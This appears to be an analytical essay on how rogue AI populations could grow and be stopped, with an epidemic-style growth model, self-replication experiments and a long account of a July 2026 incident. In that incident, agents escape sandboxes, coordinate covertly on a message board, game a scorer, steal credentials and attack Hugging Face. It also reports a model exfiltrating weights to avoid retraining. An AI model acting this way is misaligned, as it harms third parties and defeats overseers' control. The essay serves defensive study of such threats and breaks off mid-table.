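Criminals have exploited other people's models for several years. The security company Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when thieves were using stolen passwords to get into paid AI services. Sysdig estimated at the time that a victim could, in the worst case, face a bill of $46,000 a day (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). A black market in stolen access followed. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes one campaign that searched for exposed model servers on a large scale and resold access to them. In 2026 researchers also caught people using hijacked servers to run agents built for attacks.

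Between March and May, Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught three operators who had each connected an AI tool to one of its decoy servers. These servers imitate unprotected machines to record what intruders do. One operator directed an attack agent at a French auction site. Zenity blocked the attempt, but the operator kept sending commands to try again, which suggests that a person was steering the agent. Another loaded 150 attack tools but named no target. The third gave a coding agent instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, and apparently used it to take websites apart to see how they work.

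In June, Sysdig observed someone using an open Ollama server to run a tool that planned every stage of a break-in. Some of the tool's requests named commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama doesn't offer, so the operator had evidently pointed a program written for paid services at a free server. All the targets were private systems used for practice. Clark left open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose but noted that taking the compute was illegal either way.

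Symantec, another security company, described the most ambitious design in October. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a decoy captured the full instructions for an agent meant to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was meant to look for new targets, steal passwords, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect machines. By routing the work through a stranger's server, the operators avoided the cost, stayed anonymous and protected themselves from account bans.

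This design would meet almost all of these needs with stolen resources. Open servers would provide the model and its compute, mining would provide money, and other people's addresses would provide concealment. But the decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent would have worked. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, also reports that most of the decoy's 127,000 outside requests were scouting, attempts with stolen keys, or searches for exposed settings files, so attack agents may have been a small part of the traffic.

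People started all of these agents, wrote their instructions and chose their servers, so the agents do not meet the definition of rogue AI, however little supervision they had afterwards. The cases are good evidence that the supplies exist and that an agent can run on them, but no evidence that an agent would look for them unprompted.

Hijacking one AI system can also open the way to others. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into exposed AI systems and found attackers stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. In one system, the attackers had placed code where users enter their keys for AI services, apparently to intercept each new key. An owner who replaced a stolen key there without finding the code would have given the attackers the new key too.

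### Stolen and bought compute

Stolen compute is free and leaves no customer record, but the thief cannot count on keeping it. The owner may add a password, switch the machine off or notice that it has slowed down, and other hijackers may want the same processor. Bought compute is more reliable, because a hosting company has no reason to turn away a customer who pays and causes no complaints. But the customer has to pay every month and leaves records of accounts and payments.

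In ecological terms, a rogue AI population that lived entirely on hijacked servers would resemble a passenger, because it could not have got in without the owners' mistakes. If it then added damage of its own, it would resemble a back-seat driver. In both cases, securing the servers would shrink its habitat. These terms fit rented servers badly, because a server for rent is not damaged. Repair could still cut the population's income if it paid the rent through fraud or by mining cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, since both depend on weaknesses that can be fixed, but it could not affect money earned from paid work.

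A cloud company can shut down a rented server within minutes if someone recognises that the customer is a rogue agent. SentinelLABS points out that security teams often have neither a contract nor the legal authority to act on a hijacked machine in a private home. Removal may therefore be fairly easy for rented servers, which repair cannot reach, and hardest for home machines, which their owners could secure with a simple change of settings.

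Hardware bought from a shop and run in a hidden place would be hard to counter with either strategy, because it need not have a flaw for defenders to fix and no cloud company could switch it off. METR's pessimism about shutdown is most convincing in this case. But buying hardware is also the slowest and most conspicuous way to grow, since agents would have to hire or deceive people to collect the machines, install them and pay for the electricity.

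## When does removal or repair stop such a population from growing?

A rogue AI population, wherever it gets its compute, grows only if its copies start new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. Researchers at IBM began applying this reasoning to computer viruses in 1991, using mathematics from the study of epidemics. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes the approach. Each day an infected machine has some chance of passing the virus on (the birth rate) and some chance of being found and cleaned (the death rate). A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. If the birth rate is higher than the death rate, the virus may spread widely, though it can still die out early by chance. If the birth rate is lower, the virus always dies out. The point where the two rates are equal is called the epidemic threshold.

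The same reasoning applies to rogue AI, and it is more useful when the birth rate is split into parts that defenders can influence separately, as in the growth model below. The model is illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real rogue AI population.

### A simple growth model

Suppose each copy tries to break into a fixed number of hosts every day. Some of these hosts have a weakness it can exploit, and some attempts on those hosts produce a working new copy. Meanwhile, defenders find and remove copies at a steady rate.

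| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Hosts that each copy tries per day | 20 |
| v | Share of those hosts that are exploitable | 0.01 |
| s | Chance that an attempt on an exploitable host produces a new copy | 0.8 |
| r | Share of copies that defenders remove per day | 0.1 |

Each copy starts avs new copies a day, which is 20 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.16. The growth rate is avs − r, or 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06 a day, so the population doubles about every 12 days. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before defenders remove it. A copy lasts 1/r days on average, which is ten days here, so R = avs/r = 1.6. If R is below 1, the population dies out.

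The ten-day lifetime has some basis in experience, since *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. The values of a and v were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Only their product affects the growth rate, so a population that tried 2,000 hosts a day, of which 0.01% were exploitable, would grow just as fast.

This simple model ignores the fact that, as the population grows, more of the exploitable hosts already have a copy on them, and attempts on those hosts add nothing. *An Introduction to Stochastic Epidemic Models* sets out the standard equations for an infection that people can catch again after recovering. Applied here, they imply that growth stops once copies occupy a share 1 − 1/R of the exploitable hosts, which is 37.5% in the example. The simple model is therefore a guide to the early stage, when most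 exploitable hosts are still free.

### Halving the openings or doubling the removals

Repair lowers v, and removal raises r. If owners fix half of the exploitable hosts, v falls to 0.005 and R falls to 0.8. If defenders instead remove copies twice as fast, r rises to 0.2 and R also falls to 0.8. Either change alone would make the population shrink.

Removal shrinks the population faster than repair does. With r doubled, the population halves about every 17 days, compared with 35 days when v is halved. R counts the new copies each copy produces over its lifetime, and removal also shortens that lifetime from ten days to five. After repair, each copy produces fewer new copies but still survives for ten days.

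The ranking of the two strategies changes if the removal effort ends. Suppose the population starts at 1,000 copies. In one case, defenders double their removal rate for 60 days, then return to the old rate. In the other, owners halve v at the start and the repairs last.

| Day | Copies left with removal doubled until day 60 | Copies left with openings halved throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
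| 30 | 300 | 550 |
| 60 | 90 | 300 |
| 75 | 220 | 220 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 135 |

If the defenders return to their old pace of removal, the population regains in forty days what it lost in sixty. If they stopped removing copies altogether, it would double about every four days.

Removal also takes work on every infected machine. After the Code Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2001, organisations had to track down, contain and repair each one. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, calls the expense enormous. Removal work shrinks as the population does, so it is tempting to cut the budget just when few copies are left.

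### After the last copy has gone

Suppose defenders get the number of copies to zero and then return to their old pace. Someone may still have the weights and release another copy, deliberately or by accident. Whether the population grows again depends partly on chance, because defenders may find the new copy before it copies itself.

Let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The copy is either removed before it replicates, with probability r/(avs + r), or successfully replicates first, with probability avs/(avs + r). Replication leaves two copies, whose lines both die out with probability q². This gives q = (r + avs × q²)/(avs + r). When R is above 1, the relevant solution is q = 1/R, so the line of a newly released copy survives indefinitely with probability 1 − 1/R.

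With R back at 1.6, a single release has a 37.5% chance of taking off, and the chance that at least one of five separate releases does so is about 90%. If owners had halved v instead, R would still be 0.8 and every release would eventually die out, after an average of five copies including the first. Keeping r at its doubled level would give the same protection against takeoff. Complete eradication alone gives no such protection, because what happens to the next copy depends on the conditions it meets. The sea helps keep rats from returning to a cleared island, but no similar barrier keeps an open-weight model from returning.

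### What happened with viruses and worms

An accidental experiment in mass removal took place in March 1992. News reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on computers around the world on 6 March, and a very large number of people checked their machines in the days before. Among the several hundred thousand office computers that White and colleagues were tracking, reported incidents rose sharply, mostly because people found other viruses. Stoned, then the most common virus, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. For a few months afterwards there were fewer incidents than before the scare, but the researchers concluded that the clean-up had depleted viruses only temporarily. The growth model also predicts a temporary drop after a short burst of removal.

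Changes in computers had more lasting effects. The Brain virus spread when people started their machines from infected floppy disks, and it became rare once most machines started from hard disks. Stoned could spread only through the first disk drive and had begun on 5.25-inch disks, so it declined as manufacturers switched that drive to a smaller size. The Jerusalem virus often stopped Windows from starting, so users had to remove it before they could go back to work, even if they didn't know a virus was the cause. Brain and Stoned had fewer chances to spread, which lowered their birth rates, while Windows raised Jerusalem's death rate.

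Nobody made these changes to fight viruses, so they are only indirect evidence for deliberate repair. Still, they suggest that lasting conditions matter more than a single clean-up. Antivirus software also limited outbreaks within organisations, but White and colleagues doubted that it explained the worldwide trends. Even older antivirus programs detected all the common viruses, yet some of those viruses kept spreading while others nearly vanished.

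Computer virus incidents also provide evidence that the threshold is real. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. They attributed the slow growth of the rest to people exchanging software mostly with a few others nearby.

Code Red shows how repair can fall short. It was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that researchers had published about a month earlier. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled its spread as da/dt = Ka(1 − a). In their notation, a is the share of vulnerable machines infected, and K is the number of new machines each infected machine finds per hour at the start.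 K therefore corresponds to avs in the growth model. The equation has no term for removal because the worm spread much faster than people could clean machines.

On 19 July 2001, K was about 1.8. The worm had found most of the vulnerable servers by midnight, when its code made it stop spreading. It survived on a few machines with wrong clocks until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again, this time with a K of about 0.7. Because the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level.

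Repairing more than half of the machines lengthened the doubling time from about 23 minutes in July to an hour in August, but the worm still spread. Even if defenders had cleaned each infected machine after an average of one day, which would have been very fast, R would have been about 43 in July and 17 in August. Repair alone stops a population from growing only if it closes more than 1 − 1/R of the openings, which is 37.5% when R is 1.6 but about 98% when R is 43. Clean-up alone would have stopped the August outbreak only if it had been about 17 times faster than the one-day average.

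Later that year the Nimda worm spread in at least five ways, including through back doors (hidden ways in) left by another worm, Code Red II. An owner who deleted Code Red II without closing its back door would have left an opening for Nimda. In ecological terms, this was a legacy effect that led to reinvasion by a different species.

An average R can also mislead when some parts of a network are much better connected than others. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié studied hosts that cannot be reinfected once cured, which amounts to removal and repair together. They showed that a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a number that rises as hosts have more connections. A population could therefore keep growing among one company's tightly linked machines even if an average over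 the whole internet suggested it should shrink.

### How often can AI agents copy themselves?

The closest thing to a measurement of s comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which Palisade Research published in May 2026. The researchers told each agent to break into a named machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there, without telling it what the machine's weakness was. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

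Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 over a similar period, and an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, also reached 33%. These figures exclude refusals. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 drops to 72% and GPT-5.4 to 15%. The commercial models could not access their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead.

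Most of the improvement in the Claude models came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its attempts but copied the weights in only eight. A population's growth rate can therefore rise quickly if its agents get better at moving and installing software, even if they get no better at hacking. In the illustrative model, Opus 4's success rate of 6% gives an R of only 0.12 and GPT-5.4's 33% gives 0.66, so both populations would die out. At 81%, R is about 1.6. With the other values unchanged, less than a year of progress in AI takes the population from far below the threshold to well above it.

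Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In separate rounds with an older and larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each generation attacked a different target, so the decline does not prove that the copies were getting worse. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. A low success rate slows growth but does not necessarily stop it, because a copy that fails on one host can usually try again or move to another.

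A larger experiment followed in June. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 machines, each with at least one planted weakness. In 15 one-week runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations. The researchers built the worm to spread, so it was not rogue AI. Because every machine was made exploitable, the experiment, like Palisade's, provides little evidence about v.

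It does show that v means something different for an adaptive population. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching those few flaws brings v close to zero. An AI agent can look for whatever weakness a machine has, so a patch protects only the machines that have no other usable flaw. The worm of Guan and colleagues also used published descriptions to exploit three flaws that became public after its AI model's training had ended. Machines without a powerful graphics processor could still host the worm by sending their requests to infected machines that had one, which loosens the hardware limit that Palisade thought would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

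The results may overstate how fast the worm would spread, because the researchers supplied the processing power for the main runs from a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its own AI model on a new machine with a graphics processor in 69% of 32 attempts.

Palisade built a public simulator from its own measurements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes one simulated outbreak in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the tests, so a copy never has to search for a host. The researchers present the result as an upper limit.

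Growth depends heavily on the supply of targets. If only one machine in a hundred were exploitable, and each failed attempt took as long as a successful one, a single agent would produce on average about 0.1 new copies in those twelve hours. Real agents could probably reject unsuitable machines faster, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 13,000. Defenders would also remove some copies.

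Experts outside Palisade also questioned how long copies would survive. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they said that moving such large files through a monitored network would probably attract attention, which would raise r. Palisade replies in its paper that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models and that its agents did not all transfer files in the same way. Both points are plausible, since a bank with a good security team would probably notice more than 100 gigabytes leaving a server, while a small company that rents machines for AI work might not.

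The experiments also do not show how often an agent would try to replicate without being told to. If it never tried, a would be zero and the rest of the calculation would not matter. Palisade's paper cites tests in which models tried to copy themselves when they had a reason to. In one, Claude 3 Opus tried to move its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without that training was 0.5%.

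### Compute that repair does not reach

In the model so far, every new copy needs an exploitable host. A population with money could also rent servers. Let p be the number of new copies that each existing copy starts per day on rented servers. The growth rate becomes avs + p − r, and R becomes (avs + p)/r.

With p at 0.05, R starts at 2.1. Halving v lowers it only to 1.3, so the population keeps growing. Doubling r lowers it to 1.05, still just above the threshold of 1. Doing both lowers R to 0.65, and the population shrinks. With p at 0.12, fixing every exploitable host would still leave R at 1.2, and only removal or a cut in the population's income could stop the growth.

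This probably overstates the difficulty. Copies on rented machines may have a higher r than copies on hijacked ones, because hosting companies can shut them down quickly. In addition, p would fall once new copies no longer earned back what they cost. But a population can become large even if p exceeds r only for a while, and repairing hosts does nothing to prevent that.

### When new holes keep appearing

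Secure hosts keep becoming exploitable as researchers discover flaws and staff make mistakes, which the comparison in the table left out. Let f be the daily rate at which secure hosts become exploitable, and h the daily rate at which owners fix exploitable ones. Then v changes by f(1 − v) − hv each day and settles at f/(f + h). With f at 0.001 and h at 0.099, v settles at 0.01, the value in the original example. At that repair rate, a host stays exploitable for about ten days on average.

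Under these conditions, if owners cut v to 0.005 with a single burst of patching and then return to their old habits, half of the improvement disappears in about a week. To keep v at 0.005, they would have to fix hosts in about five days instead of ten, or prevent half of the new weaknesses from appearing. Automatic updates and safer default settings can do this without anyone having to remember, so their effect lasts longer than that of a one-off campaign.

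Suppose the agents themselves create openings, for example by discovering unknown flaws, and this raises f tenfold to 0.01. If owners repair at the same pace as before, v rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. With the other original values, R rises from 1.6 to nearly 15, and the population doubles about twice a day. To bring R below 1 through repair, owners would have to fix each host in about 15 hours, instead of a little over six days. If defenders relied on removal alone, they would have to find and delete each copy within about 16 hours on average.

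The calculation treats f as fixed, but f may rise with the number of agents looking for flaws. In that case, removing agents would also slow the rate at which new flaws appear, and repair would get harder every week that defenders let the population grow.

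## What does the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show about clean-up and repair?

In July 2026 OpenAI had to clean up twice after its own agents. Early in the month it closed the flaws that agents had used to break into one of its internal services, and let testing continue. Within two days agents had found another way out, and they went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Later in the month OpenAI stopped the tests, withdrew the service and locked away the model behind most of the activity. These responses offer a rare chance to see repair and removal used against capable AI agents, although they were not planned as an experiment.

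### The openings before July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a program on its own servers that stores copies of software packages. Many sandboxes used the same credential to access Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, agents in training received tasks in May that they could not complete because a file was missing or a link was blocked. On 12 May one agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential let them write files. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet through a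 flaw in Artifactory, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to it.

An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. No software patch would have fixed this organisational weakness.

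### The clean-up of 5 and 6 July

The agents sent so much traffic to Artifactory that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with scripts that let agents run commands on the service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July it had brought a rebuilt version online, blocked the known flaws, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and reported the main vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect.

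Most of this was repair. Revoking the credentials was removal, but OpenAI did not withdraw the models. It paused some tests and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that the new experiments involved launching at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel.

At first the repairs seemed to hold. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Just after midnight on 8 July another attempt succeeded, less than 47 hours after the service had come back online. That afternoon agents began leaving messages again, this time in folder names instead of inside files. The minimal permissions they needed to install software also allowed them to create folders.

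The growth model predicts that the effect of a single round of repairs will fade if new openings keep appearing. In this incident it faded within two days, because OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but the service itself could still reach the internet.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later investigated what the agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had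 trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automatic scorer. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

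On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents combined stolen access with flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on a single worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

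At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer.

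The accidental removal of many agents, including the leaders, weakened the attack but did not end it. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole credentials from machines in four cloud regions that afternoon and copied Hugging Face's source code shortly after midnight. The board still held the credentials and methods that earlier agents had shared, which probably made it easier for others to continue.

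Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, removed the intruders' footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Transcripts of the agents' work confirm that they lost access at about this time, and one agent posted on the board that a stolen credential no longer worked. Removal and repair together were therefore effective, although there were far fewer agents to lock out than there had been two days earlier.

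### What the agents left behind

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also returned to Artifactory, where on 13 July they stole the key the service used to sign administrator passes. Six days later, agents in a separate test found key material and code for forging passes in a part of Artifactory that they could read without logging in. They made a new pass and regained administrator access. These agents ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack.

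An ecologist would call the leftover key a legacy effect and the second model's arrival a reinvasion. Shutting down every agent that took part in the theft would not have prevented the reinvasion, because the key would still have worked. OpenAI would also have had to replace the key and clear the files from the store. This is only one case, and both models came from the same company, so it is weak evidence of how often unrelated AI systems would use what the others leave behind.

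The re-entry also shows how much agents can do while people are investigating. Monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eleven days after agents had regained access to the internet. That delay is close to the ten-day median detection time used in the growth model. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring software. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

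### The response from 19 July

OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident on 20 July, when its staff warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. By then, OpenAI's response was much broader than the clean-up at the start of the month.

| What OpenAI acted on | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
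| Running tests | Paused a number of them, then resumed | Stopped ExploitGym and blocked new launches |
| The main model | Kept using it | Shut it down and locked its weights away |
| Artifactory | Rebuilt it and blocked known flaws | Removed it from the research environment |
| Accounts and credentials | Revoked agents' credentials and withheld the shared one from new runs | Deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
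| Message board | Erased it without meaning to | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |
| Outbound connections | Restricted requests through Artifactory | Denied all of them at first |

OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised group of servers and required research runs to use a more isolated type of sandbox. Shutting down the main model took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found another saved version still in use. Finding that version took ten days from the first alert, even though OpenAI owned the machines and had the authority to switch off anything on them.

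OpenAI's longer-term plan covers security, monitoring, alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and incident response. Much of the security work is repair. OpenAI is putting high-risk code in separate virtual machines, limiting the routes to the internet and developing tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses. It wants several independent barriers around each sandbox, so that one unknown flaw does not open a way out.

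Other parts of the plan should make removal faster. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once. It has also expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run.

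OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

These measures require more computing and have delayed training. Forlini reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for the affected parts of training. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, was still on hold in late August.

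The alignment work does not fit neatly under either removal or repair. OpenAI plans to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training would make agents less likely to go rogue, but it would not change a copy that had already escaped.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI set the period for the outside inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Six closely matched questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the earlier training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards,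 the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, although they accepted free use of its models for their analysis. They could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention.

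The volume of material was also a problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not catch it lying, but they found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

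Their inquiry therefore gives independent support to the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents, though it used data that OpenAI supplied. It gives much less support to the events that matter most for comparing removal with repair. The erasure of the first board, the re-entry on 19 July and the entire later response are known almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report included almost no verbatim reasoning from its models and none from its employees. Without the employees' reasoning, it is hard to judge why staff let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July.

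### Weak systems or badly trained agents?

Weak security could explain much of the incident. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same credential. Hugging Face users and a customer of another online storage service had left working credentials where anyone could find them. The agents launched much of their attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had made available without a login. On 19 July, agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a recent, publicly known flaw in its operating system. Ordinary security work could have fixed all of these weaknesses. If they were the main cause, the agents resembled passengers, and repair should have come first.

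But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face, which no one could have patched in advance. A sandbox with no route to the internet, even through a supporting service, might have contained the agents anyway. The failure of the July repairs is therefore stronger evidence against fixing flaws one at a time than against redesigning the system around them.

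There is also good evidence that the agents were part of the problem. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing and exploiting the systems around them. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no function to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

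OpenAI then tested whether different instructions would change the behaviour by giving models the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its coding product. In these preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. This suggests that weak security around the models does not fully explain the attack.

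That result is encouraging but difficult to interpret. OpenAI describes the baseline instructions only as lightweight and generic, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company did not publish the prompt its agents received. The agents in the incident already had a clear rule. According to Wijk and colleagues, their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The experiment also changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, so it cannot show which helped.

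Even a very large reduction might not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running. A 99 per cent reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. One agent started the main board, and one found the 14 credentials that others then used. Defenders also can't choose the instructions of a rogue AI that has escaped, so this remedy is useful mainly to the companies that run agents.

### How the weaknesses shaped the agents

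The evidence best fits an interaction between the two causes. The weaknesses in OpenAI's systems were present during the main model's training and helped teach it the behaviour that later caused the damage. Agents with broken tasks looked for unintended ways to finish them, and training sometimes rewarded them when they succeeded. The main model's training began on 11 June, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. By then the first message board had existed for about a month, and the new model could benefit from what earlier models had written there.

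Erasing the board achieved so little partly because the rebuild deleted the messages without changing what the model had learned. OpenAI confirms that the agents that created a new board on 8 July had trained while the old one was available. It also found that agents in training had occasionally improvised other ways to communicate, and that the more serious cases, such as sharing data, became more common as training went on. OpenAI does not claim to have proved that this training caused the July attack, and no experiment has compared the model with an otherwise identical one trained in a secure environment.

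The tasks added to the pressure. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. This group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up more than 40 times as often as the others. Agents that used more reasoning effort were also more likely to find the board, so some of the effect may come from hard tasks keeping agents at work longer and giving them more time to explore.

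The board then changed how the agents behaved. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because its task did not permit an attack on Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Most of the agents ran on the same model, so the model alone cannot explain every decision.

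OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and later came to see it as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI still wrongly thinks the problem is mostly prosaic.

If the interaction account is right, the timing of repair matters a great deal. Fixing Artifactory and the broken tasks in May would have closed an opening and also stopped training from rewarding agents for using it. By July the same repairs could only close the opening, because the model had already learned to look for openings. The agents were also adding weaknesses of their own by then, such as the stolen signing key.

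### Why neither response was a clean test

In the clean-up of early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them running on the model that had just exploited those flaws. The result is good evidence that a partial repair fails under conditions this unfavourable. A thorough repair might still have worked, as might the same repair with a less persistent model.

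In its response from 19 July, OpenAI withdrew the model, the test, the package store and the network connections within about a week. If similar attacks stopped afterwards, nobody could tell which measure was responsible. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

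A better experiment would have changed one thing at a time, for example by running a different model in the unrepaired environment. The re-entry on 19 July came close to this by chance. A different model entered an environment that still contained the old key and soon gained administrator access. This suggests that withdrawing only the model that led the attack would have left OpenAI exposed, although the new model may have learned similar habits in training.

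The incident also provides little evidence about removing a population that has escaped. The agents sent commands to machines at Hugging Face and Modal, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's compute, so they had broken out without fully escaping. Their number depended mainly on how many tests OpenAI launched, so the reproduction number in the growth model does not apply to them. OpenAI's main difficulty was noticing what its agents were doing. Once it decided to stop ExploitGym, it took about a day to block every new launch and did not need permission from the owners of any outside computers.

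## How well does removal work once software has spread?

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it owned the computers that ran their models. If copies spread to other people's computers, defenders would have to find them, work out who controls them and the machines they run on, and get the right to act. All three usually become harder as software moves further from the company that made it.

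| Measure | What defenders have to find out | Authority they need | Where it stops |
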